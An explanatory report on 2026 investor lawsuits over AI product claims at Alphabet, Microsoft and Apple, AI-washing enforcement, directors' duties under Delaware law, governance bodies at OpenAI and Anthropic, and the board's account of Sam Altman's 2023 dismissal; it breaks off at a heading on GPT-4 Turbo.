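Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026) describes the complaint in detail. Chris Stewart wants to represent everyone who bought Alphabet securities between May 19 and July 16. He accuses the company, Pichai and chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi of hiding from investors that the model's training results were disappointing and that its launch would therefore be significantly delayed.

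*Alphabet Investors Sue Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Delay* (Levine, 2026) reports that Alphabet had not responded in court by early October. Companies sued by investors usually wait to respond until the court has chosen an investor to lead the case, because that investor normally files a new complaint. The closest Alphabet has come to an answer is Google's statement to Reuters in July that it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and "shipping quickly across a wide range of models".

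### How strong is the case against Alphabet?

The suit's main weakness is that the only training setback Stewart cites happened in late June, after both of Pichai's statements. Bot Mutiny points out that he alleges earlier problems without giving a source for when they began. From Bloomberg's report, Li (2026) inferred in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* that development "saw a reset" between the conference and the missed launch. If so, Pichai may have honestly expected to meet the date when he gave it.

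Bloomberg's report is also consistent with a less innocent explanation. Google changed the data to improve the model's skills, so somebody there was presumably already unhappy with them. And on July 16 the model was only 16 days past the end of June, which is hard to reconcile with "months behind schedule". Perhaps Bloomberg's sources expected the work to take several more months. Or perhaps Google had already missed an earlier internal deadline when Pichai promised June, which would help Stewart a great deal. Some of the 10 employees may know which is right, but Stewart's complaint relies on public information and contains nothing like the board papers in the Larkfield example.

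Even with better evidence, Stewart would have trouble with the June date because it was a forecast. According to Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*, the complaint says Pichai made the model seem "on track for a successful launch". The Northern District of California, where the case was filed, must follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling that a bare "on track" is forward-looking. To get past the safe harbor, Stewart would have to show at least that Pichai actually knew June was unrealistic. Stewart argues that the statements described existing facts, and that the executives knew they were false in any case.

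"Showing great improvements" is more open to challenge because it described the model as it was in May. Alphabet could call the phrase puffery, and could also argue that it was true because Pichai was comparing the model with earlier versions of Gemini. A model can be much better than its predecessor and still disappoint the people building it if competitors have improved faster. Babu reports that some Google staff were worried about this as OpenAI and Anthropic released models that outperformed Gemini.

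Pichai was slightly more cautious with journalists. At a briefing before the conference he said, "We are still testing and refining it," according to eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target*. This helps Alphabet, because he told the public that the model was unfinished. But nearly every model needs refining in the month before release, so his remark would not have alerted readers to a problem.

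Stewart also has to show that Pichai intended to deceive investors or was reckless. The share sale gives Pichai a possible motive, especially since $40 billion of the money was to come from sales expected to begin in the third quarter, according to PPC Land's *Alphabet raises $85 billion to bet everything on AI infrastructure* (2026). Courts usually give such a motive little weight, because almost every company wants to sell its shares at a high price. The timing also weakens the argument, because a false June date would come to light by the end of June, before most of those later sales.

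The investors' losses may be smaller than the 4.4% fall suggests. Bloomberg published its story at about 2 p.m., and the 4.4% covers the whole trading day. Babu put the fall after the report at nearly 3%. The shares had closed at $370.92 the day before, so

3% × $370.92 ≈ $11 a share,

compared with $16.46 for the full day. People who bought in July would have a further problem, since they could see that June had passed without a launch, even if they did not know why.

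Stewart's lawyers have since described a wider case. Glancy Law's *Alphabet Inc* (2026) extends the period to October 28 and adds an allegation about AI Mode, which answers Google searches with AI. On October 28, Alphabet reported quarterly search revenue of $63.35 billion, about $1.6 billion less than analysts had expected. Managers said that AI Mode's growth had affected revenue because AI Mode searches earned less. The main class of shares fell 12.6% the next day. The investors allege that Alphabet hid this effect.

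This allegation may prove stronger than the original one because it concerns conditions in June and could be checked against Alphabet's own records of what AI Mode searches and ordinary searches earned then. In the June presentation, Pichai had told investors that people who use AI features in Search "use Search more". That could be a half-truth if Alphabet knew that the extra searches earned much less. But the investors would need to show that the effect was already material, and search revenue had grown 19% in the latest quarter Alphabet had reported.

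Other shareholders have brought separate suits, including one on behalf of people who bought shares in the June offerings. These investors allege that the offering documents described problems with innovation and technology spending as future risks when those problems had already begun, according to EconoTimes' *Rosen Law Firm Announces Alphabet Class Action Over June 2026 Offerings* (2026). If the suit relies on Section 11, Pichai's private beliefs would matter less, but the investors would still have to show that the documents were misleading in June.

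Another investor has sued Pichai and 12 others over copyright and voice-data risks in Google's AI training. According to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026), the suit links those risks to $169.6 billion of share buybacks. A company that buys back its shares while bad news is hidden may pay too much for them.

### Copilot at Microsoft and Siri at Apple

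The main 2026 suit against Microsoft concerns products that were already on sale. A pension fund for police and firefighters in St. Clair Shores, Michigan, filed it on June 12 against the company, chief executive Satya Nadella, chief financial officer Amy Hood and two other executives. Levine's *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) sets out the claims, which cover statements made between May 2025 and January 2026. The fund alleges that executives praised the company's AI assistants, called Copilot, and its cloud business, Azure, while leaving out the following problems:

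- Copilot had serious usability and technical problems and was losing market share.
- Few business customers were converting to paid Copilot subscriptions.
- Microsoft's own flagship AI model ranked well below competitors on several benchmarks.
- Microsoft had to divert computing capacity from profitable Azure customers to improve Copilot and support AI research.

The fund also alleges that Microsoft's filings warned that some of these problems might happen when they already had. Facebook's investors made the same kind of argument about Cambridge Analytica.

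These are mostly claims about the present, so the safe harbor for forecasts should matter less than it does for Alphabet. But some of the facts may not have been hidden, since anyone can look up a published benchmark ranking. Copilot subscriptions and the division of computing capacity are a stronger basis for alleging concealment, because only Microsoft had the full figures.

On January 28, 2026, Microsoft said it had 15 million paid seats for its main business version of Copilot, roughly 3% of its 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats. Hood also said that Azure would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if it had received all the AI chips the company had recently brought into use. Her answer confirmed that Microsoft was giving some chips to other work, but it also lets Microsoft argue that the effect on Azure's growth was small.

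Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* describes a second suit, in which shareholders say that Microsoft's leaders promoted its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI while the company fell behind other developers and broke copyright law to train its models. The copyright allegation looks difficult to prove because courts are still working out when training on copyrighted material is legal, and executives who sincerely think their company followed the law are not lying about it.

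The court had not ruled on the merits of the pension fund's case by mid-June, and investors had until August 11 to ask to lead it. A decision on whether the case can go ahead is therefore unlikely before 2027.

*Tucker v. Apple*, filed in June 2025, more closely resembles the Alphabet suit. In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could draw on a user's messages and emails and carry out tasks across several apps. Apple advertised the features with the iPhone 16, then postponed them in March 2025. Shareholders accused the company of understating how long it needed to add advanced AI to Siri. They alleged losses that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to giga.law's *Shareholders Sue Apple for Overstating Progress on AI Features*.

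Eric Tucker, the shareholder who sued, alleges that Apple had no working prototype of the Siri features when it announced them, and so could not reasonably have believed that they would be ready for the iPhone 16. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, rejected a similar criticism in interviews that month. He said that Apple had filmed real, working software for the demonstration, but that its first design had proved too unreliable to release.

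Both men could be partly right, because software that works once on camera may fail too often to sell. In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that a senior Siri manager had told staff the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. That was nine months after the June 2024 demonstration, so it doesn't show how well they worked then. Investors would probably want Apple's files on the success rate on the day of filming and on who had seen that figure.

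### When people do the work of the AI

Regulators have brought simpler cases. Most concern AI washing, which means overstating to investors or customers what a company's AI does.

In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said it used its clients' data, such as spending and social media activity, to help its AI choose investments, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", a claim it could not support. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

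According to the SEC, Delphia admitted to the agency's examiners in 2021 that it had not used client data in this way, but it kept making the claim publicly in some places until 2023. The SEC had an easier legal task than Stewart has, because the statute that covers investment advisers lets it punish some misleading statements without proving intent to deceive.

In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had first failed to tell investors that the speech recognition in its product belonged to another company. After switching to its own technology, it said the product removed the need for people to take orders, when most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances and its cooperation.

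In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a civil suit. The app was supposed to buy products from any online store with a single tap. Saniger raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed almost all purchases without human help. Prosecutors and the SEC alleged that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors, many at a call center in the Philippines, were entering the orders by hand.

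Nate tracked how many purchases it had automated. According to prosecutors, Saniger restricted access to that figure, told staff it was a trade secret, and instructed them to hide the contractors' role from outsiders. Most employees might therefore have given an investor an honest but mistaken answer about the technology. The company ran out of money in early 2023, and its investors lost almost all the money they had put in.

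Unlike most AI-washing cases, the SEC's case over Kubient, an advertising technology company, included allegations about what a director knew. Before going public in 2020, Kubient reported $1.3 million of revenue from using customers' data to test its AI tool for detecting advertising fraud. It had not done the tests, and its chief executive, Paul Roberts, had staff prepare fake reports of the results. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The SEC also charged the former head of the board's audit committee, alleging that she had learned of the problem, failed to investigate properly and misled the company's auditor.

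The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can also act against deceptive claims to customers without proving intent. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without good evidence.

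The AI-washing cases the SEC brought in 2024 and 2025 involved companies far smaller than the leading AI developers. Regulators are paying more attention to larger companies. Bot Mutiny reports that the SEC has looked into whether OpenAI misled its investors, and that in September 2026 the FTC confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible harms to consumers.

### Which claims succeed?

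| Case | What the company allegedly misstated | Present or future | Result or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Whether its AI used client data | Present | $225,000 penalty |
| Presto | Whether its product needed people to take orders | Present | SEC settlement without a fine |
| Kubient | Whether it had tested its AI tool for customers | Past | Chief executive convicted |
| Nate | How many purchases its AI completed | Present | Founder charged in 2025 |
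| Microsoft | Copilot's problems and their cost to Azure | Mostly present | Investors sued in 2026 |
| Apple | Whether the new Siri worked, and when it would be ready | Both | Investors sued in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Gemini 3.5 Pro's progress and launch date | Mostly future | Investors sued in 2026 |

In each of the three cases that ended in a penalty, settlement or conviction, the company had misdescribed something that already existed or had already happened, as Enron and Theranos had. Investigators could answer the main question by finding out who or what had done the work. They didn't have to judge whether Nate's AI was good, because they could tell from the orders that people were completing them. Suits about whether a product was good enough, or when it would be, are harder.

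But that comparison overstates how much the wording of a claim matters. Regulators can investigate first and drop weak cases. We also can't infer much from three small companies' settlements about how a judge would have ruled. Delphia and Global Predictions may have decided that settling was cheaper than going to court, whereas Alphabet can afford to defend itself for years.

Upstart, an online lender, had told investors that its AI was better than traditional credit scores at judging who would repay a loan. Upstart's results worsened when the economy changed, and investors sued. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed the claims based on vaguer praise for the technology but let investors pursue those based on statements about what the model could do, including how well it responded to economic change. The ruling shows that a court may treat a statement about an AI model's current abilities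 as factual, even when the ability is hard to measure, though it did not establish that Upstart had misled anyone.

Leading developers make many precise claims about the present that outsiders cannot easily check. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous fall, as Li notes. Like Nate's rate of automation, this is a figure the company can calculate from its own records. Nothing suggests that Google's number is wrong. If it were, and investors could show that it mattered to the share price, they would have a clearer false statement to sue over than a missed launch date.

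## What must executives tell their own board?

If Larkfield's chief executive hides a failed training run from the board, the directors must rely on corporate law, which requires executives to volunteer important information to them. A chief executive can therefore breach a duty to the board by staying silent, even when it would be lawful not to tell investors.

### Which state's law applies?

The duties of a company's leaders depend on the state where it is incorporated, not on where its offices are. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives its address as San Francisco and its state of incorporation as Delaware. Alphabet is also a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's operating company. Meta was one when it went public, but the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2025 that it was considering reincorporating in Texas. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Microsoft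 is incorporated in Washington State.

Judges in other states often follow Delaware decisions because the state's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury, has decided so many such cases. Texas has deliberately departed from Delaware's approach to derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its own leaders. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies block these suits by anyone who owns less than a minimum share of the stock, which the company can set as high as 3%. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $30 billion in stock.

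### The duty of candor

The leading case on deceiving a board is *Mills v. Macmillan* (1989), about an auction of the publisher Macmillan. The bidders were Robert Maxwell, a British newspaper owner, and the investment firm KKR, which planned to give Macmillan's top managers a stake. Macmillan's chief executive, Edward Evans, called KKR and revealed Maxwell's bid. Neither Evans nor the company's president, who was on the call, told the directors about it, and the directors approved a deal with KKR.

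The Delaware Supreme Court called this silence a fraud on the board. It reasoned that directors who rely on their officers assume the information they receive is accurate and complete. When officers deceive them for personal gain, the board's decision loses the protection normally given to business judgments, and a court can undo the decision.

*City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020) dealt with how important a fact must be before an executive has to tell the board. John Haley, chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson, was negotiating a merger with the insurance broker Willis. A large Willis shareholder showed him a pay proposal worth up to $165 million for running the merged company. The shareholders who sued said Haley then renegotiated the merger terms without telling the Towers board about the proposal. Haley's side answered that the directors already expected him to be paid more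 for the bigger job.

The court let the suit proceed. Officers must disclose a personal interest if it is relevant and large enough to be important to the directors' decision. The shareholders did not have to show that the directors would have decided differently. The defendants later settled this case and a related federal one for a total of $90 million.

Both cases involved the sale of a company and an executive with something to gain, so they are a less certain guide to what executives must tell the board about a failed training run. But the Court of Chancery stated more broadly in *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010) that officers have to give the board the information it needs to do its job. Investors have no comparable right to information, and the safe harbor for forecasts made to them does not cover a board paper.

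If Larkfield's directors are about to approve a $20 billion data center for a model that has a 30% chance of being late, the chief executive should tell them about that risk. Whether the chief executive must tell them is less clear if no board decision depends on it. Officers don't have to pass on every test result. A chief executive who honestly dismissed a bad score as noise would probably not owe damages for being wrong, because Delaware courts require at least gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake.

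The head of research normally has to tell only the chief executive about a problem, so the board may not hear of it unless the chief executive passes it on. *In re McDonald's* (2023) partly addresses this. Shareholders alleged that the restaurant chain's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers, like directors, have an oversight duty. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area and report serious warnings upward. They may also have to report a problem outside their area if it is alarming enough.

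At an AI developer, this duty would cover a head of security who knew that outsiders could steal the company's models, or a head of safety who saw staff skipping required tests. Shareholders would have to prove bad faith. Laster dismissed the McDonald's suit a few weeks later for other reasons.

### What can directors rely on, and what can they demand?

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, provided the directors chose those people with reasonable care and reasonably believe them competent in the subject. An outside director of Larkfield does not have to rerun the benchmarks. But directors cannot safely rely on a report they have good reason to doubt.

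Each director may also examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, and the Court of Chancery can order the company to hand them over. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court described this right as essentially unfettered and applied it even to legal advice the company had received. The right has exceptions, such as when a director and the company have openly become opponents.

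In practice, a director has to suspect something before asking for the right file. The law also refers to records, so it is unclear whether a director could insist on testing an unreleased model or questioning the researchers who built it. A board majority can order the chief executive to cooperate, but a director acting alone may need a lawyer and several weeks to get the same access.

### The board's oversight duty

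*In re Caremark* (1996) and later cases established that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must act on its warnings, so they cannot avoid responsibility by never asking about those risks. Shareholders who sue have to show that the directors knew they were failing in this duty, which makes these claims among the hardest in corporate law to win.

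In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, yet the board had no committee for it, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers had given the board favorable news about safety and withheld unfavorable reports.

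### What Boeing's directors did not hear

Boeing's shareholders made the same argument after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. They obtained more than 44,100 internal documents before writing their complaint, so the case gives an unusually detailed view of what executives told a board. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021), in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true when deciding whether the suit could go ahead, and those allegations were never tested at trial.

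In 2011, while Boeing was losing ground to its competitor Airbus, Boeing's directors approved the MAX, a version of an existing airliner with larger engines. Three people at the meeting recalled that no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The engines tended to tilt the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS depended on a single external sensor of a kind that often failed. Boeing found in internal analyses that a failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would respond within four.

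| Period | What managers knew | What directors heard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first crash | Engineers had questioned the single sensor, and a plant manager was hesitant to put family on a Boeing plane | Reports on cost, production and certification, with no sign of a briefing on MCAS |
| Early November 2018, after the first crash | The sensor could fail, and the software could then push the nose down repeatedly | The fleet was safe |
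| Mid-November 2018, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS | The pilots' manuals had no substantive description of MCAS | The article was "categorically false" |
| February 2019 | The chief executive and the general counsel learned early that year of texts in which Boeing's chief technical pilot admitted having lied to regulators, "unknowingly" | The chief executive's monthly report did not mention the crash |

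After the first crash, US regulators estimated that the fleet would have a fatal MCAS accident every two to three years without a fix. Boeing's own assessment was consistent with that. The directors could have learned much of this by asking. They had no committee responsible for airplane safety, and the company's internal safety review board had no way to report to them. Their first call about the crash was "optional". At a two-day meeting in December, they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash, and five more for a list of eight business issues that included late MAX deliveries. In February they decided to delay any investigation, and the second plane crashed on March 10.

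David Calhoun, the lead director and later chief executive, then gave newspaper interviews with the internal aim of portraying the board as having "exercised appropriate oversight". He said that the directors had met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the MAX, and that they had met within 24 hours of the second crash and recommended grounding it. Zurn found that, on the facts alleged, each claim was knowingly false.

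Zurn counted those interviews against the directors, as evidence that Calhoun, at least, had known what proper oversight would involve. The directors responded in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the court had seen only a partial record, and that complete transcripts would help their case.

Zurn let the oversight claims proceed against the directors but dismissed those against Boeing's officers, who had known far more. The claims belonged to Boeing, and the shareholders had not explained why its board could not decide whether to sue the officers. The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to keep a board safety committee, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

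The reforms helped Boeing's directors win the next case. Shareholders sued again after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, and Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. According to Zurn (2026), in *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, the directors had discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and their safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) adds that the directors had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

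The two Boeing cases suggest that an AI developer's directors are fairly safe from liability if they set up regular reporting on dangerous capabilities and respond to what they read, even if their decisions turn out to be wrong. Courts are stricter about breaches of law than about ordinary business risks, and until recently few laws dealt with the safety of AI models. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, gives shareholders a clearer legal standard to cite.

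### When the board knows the public account is false

Some directors are well informed and let the company mislead outsiders anyway. The facts of *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) resemble what could happen with an AI benchmark. Clovis was a small drug company with a promising treatment for lung cancer. Under its trial rules, it could count a patient as a success only if a second scan confirmed that the tumor was shrinking. According to shareholders, directors knew that managers were also counting unconfirmed cases, which raised the published success rate to about 60%. When the company released the confirmed rates, which were roughly half that, its shares fell by about 70%. The Court of Chancery let an oversight claim against the directors proceed.

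Directors who spread a false account themselves face a more direct claim under *Malone v. Brincat* (1998). Shareholders of Mercury Finance, a lender, alleged that its directors had knowingly overstated its earnings for years and destroyed about $2 billion of value. The trial court dismissed the case because the directors had not been asking shareholders to vote or sell. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and held that directors who knowingly give out false information, and so harm the company or its shareholders, breach their duty even if they aren't asking shareholders to act. The court found the complaint badly framed but let the shareholders rewrite it.

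Under *Malone*, directors must disclose all material facts when they ask shareholders to vote. At other times they only have to avoid knowingly deceiving shareholders. Larkfield's directors could therefore keep quiet about the model that broke into banking software, but they could not approve a shareholder letter saying that no such model existed.

Only the company and its shareholders can claim under the rule, so it does not help other people harmed by an AI model. If the false letter kept the share price high and criminals later robbed a bank with a similar model, the bank's customers could not use *Malone*. A federal statute passed in the same year also blocks most large class actions under state law over misleading statements about listed shares. It still allows derivative suits, and claims by investors in private companies such as OpenAI.

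Directors who discover that the public account is false should press for a correction and make sure the minutes record that they did. If the other directors refuse, resigning may limit their exposure to later statements, though not to those they have already approved. They cannot simply tell a journalist, because they owe the company confidentiality, but federal law protects reports of possible securities violations to the SEC. Their personal risk is greater before a public offering, because Section 11 can make them liable for a misleading prospectus.

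### The derivative suit against Alphabet's directors

On November 11, 2026, Alphabet shareholder Phil Rosen accused the company's board of ignoring warnings and misleading investors in *Rosen v. Pichai*, a suit over AI training data and $169.6 billion of share buybacks. The 13 defendants include ten directors, among them Sundar Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. According to Rijo, Rosen alleges that they let Google train its models on pirated books, copied images and music, and recorded voices while telling investors that its AI was "responsible". Alphabet had not responded in court by late November.

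The complaint alleges breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading statements in the documents shareholders receive before they vote. Rosen wants damages paid to Alphabet, the return of executives' pay, and court-ordered changes to how the board checks compliance with copyright and privacy law.

Authors, artists and musicians had already sued Google over training data, and Rosen can use those suits to show that the directors had warning. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* quotes the complaint's phrase "tidal wave of litigation". But investors could read about the same suits, which makes it harder to argue that the board hid the risk from them. The directors can also say, as Microsoft's executives might, that they honestly believed the training was legal.

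The claim about buybacks has a practical difficulty. Rosen says Alphabet paid inflated prices for 1.147 billion shares between April 2023 and November 2025. The average price was

$169.629 billion ÷ 1.147 billion ≈ $148 a share.

The shares closed at about $371 in mid-July 2026. Rosen could reply that an honest account would have made them even cheaper, but he would need to show by how much.

He must first get past the rule that protected Boeing's officers. If the ten directors he is suing make up the whole board, he must show that at least five of them could not fairly decide whether Alphabet should sue. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a similar recent shareholder case about Apple's training data. In another, an Oklahoma pension fund sued Alphabet's directors in September over repeated privacy violations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet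 Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026). That fund can cite a longer record of official penalties as warnings than he can.

### Special bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have overseers besides the usual board. Both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

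| Body | Information it can expect | How it can force the issue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit in control | What the company's directors and managers share, and a shareholder's right to inspect records | Replace the company's directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The company board's safety papers, and its chair's seat as an observer at board meetings | Stop a model's release |
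| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Notice of major changes in governance | Investigate, or go to court |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advance notice of some major company decisions | Elect different directors, unless founders and employees overrule it |
| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation | A report at least every two years on its public purpose | Sue, if they own enough shares |

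The public purpose probably widens what executives have to tell directors. In an ordinary company, harm to outsiders matters to the board mainly if it breaks the law or could cost money. Directors who must weigh the public interest need to hear about such harm even if it would never affect profits. Members of the public cannot enforce the duty to weigh the public interest, and in a listed company only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares.

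OpenAI's arrangements date from its reorganization in October 2025. Because a charity controlled the company, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to stop the change, but they agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

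The committee's veto is the strongest tool in the table, because executives must satisfy the committee before releasing a model. It is much weaker for a model that the company only uses internally, since there is no release to stop. Kolter, the observer, largely depends on the same papers as the company's directors, so executives who misled the board would probably mislead him too. The Foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members in 2025. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board.

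The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that their trust would receive notice before certain actions that could significantly alter the company. In its 2024 safety policy, the company also promised to send the trustees the capability reports behind important decisions to release models. The board can change that policy, so it gives the trustees a weaker basis for demanding information than a right in the company's charter would.

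The trustees could get information indirectly through the directors they elect, who each have the right to inspect records. Delaware courts have sometimes let directors share what they learn with the investor who appointed them. It is less certain whether directors could share it with a trust that has a public mission.

According to its prospectus, Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). With the employees' support, the founders can overrule the Trust until enough of them leave (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

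The founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the board is supposed to oversee. If the trustees suspected these executives of hiding test results, they could elect more demanding directors, but the outcome might depend on how the employees voted. This is a stronger check than Theranos's directors had on Holmes, and it would work best if employees knew the test results.

### Why dismissal is easy and damages are rare

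A board that thinks its chief executive has misled it can dismiss him or her by majority vote without proving anything to a judge, as OpenAI's directors did when they removed Altman in 2023. But staff and investors may side with the chief executive, and the employment contract may require a large payment unless the company can prove serious misconduct. Boeing described chief executive Dennis Muilenburg's departure as a retirement, which let him keep share awards worth about $38.6 million.

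Companies occasionally recover such money. McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, and let him keep a generous exit package after he denied having any others. It later found photographs of other relationships on its email servers and sued him for deceiving the board. In 2021 he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million. A board that accused its chief executive of overstating a model's progress would rarely have evidence as clear as a specific false answer and photographs that disproved it.

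Damages are also rare because the claim against a deceitful executive belongs to the company. The directors normally decide whether to bring it, and a lawsuit could reveal how few questions they had asked. Most large companies' charters protect directors from damages for carelessness. Delaware has allowed similar protection for senior officers since 2022, but it does not apply when the company sues them or shareholders sue on its behalf. Officers are therefore more exposed than directors to damages for gross negligence, such as in preparing board papers.

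When shareholders do win a settlement, it tends to be small compared with the harm. Boeing estimated in 2020 that the MAX crisis had cost it $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion in litigation. The $237.5 million shareholder settlement was about 1% of that total, and insurers paid it. Meta's directors and officers settled a suit over privacy failures for $190 million in 2025, after the company had paid a $5 billion federal fine.

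Courts can also undo a decision that executives obtained by deceiving the board, as in *Macmillan*. This works for a merger that has not closed or a contract the company has not yet carried out. It would do little good if Larkfield's directors had approved the public release of a model's weights, the files needed to run it, because nobody could retrieve the copies.

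## What did OpenAI's executives tell its board before November 2023?

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023), but gave no examples. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Their examples came out over the next two and a half years, first in interviews and a book, and then under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

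At the time, a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever and the three outsiders signed Altman's dismissal on November 16. The outsiders were only half the board, so they could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever.

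### ChatGPT's launch

Toner says the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. She first said so on a podcast in May 2024 (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She repeated it under oath in a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

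Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

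OpenAI has answered that the launch was a small matter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Few people expected it to become a huge success, and Altman could have left it out of his reports without meaning to deceive anyone. But if the directors objected as strongly as Zilis says, he knew from then on that they expected to hear about launches.

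### What had the safety panel approved?

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed new models and features before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that this panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one. This account comes from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, as summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

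Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated the same episode for the *New Yorker* in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), Farrow wrote that Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. Toner had said more generally on the podcast that Altman repeatedly gave the board "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes", Fortune (2024) reported.

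These three accounts agree, but they may all come from Toner and a few colleagues, so they are not independent confirmations. The details come from journalists and an unsworn interview. IBTimes UK notes that Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events in the *New Yorker* article. Even if Toner is right about the paperwork, Altman might have misremembered which features the panel had approved, or repeated a subordinate's mistake. Records of what the panel approved and what Altman had seen before he spoke would help settle the matter.

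Hagey reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the panel had approved it and that Altman did not tell the board, an alleged omission that the directors also complained about. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

### GPT-4 Turbo's safety review

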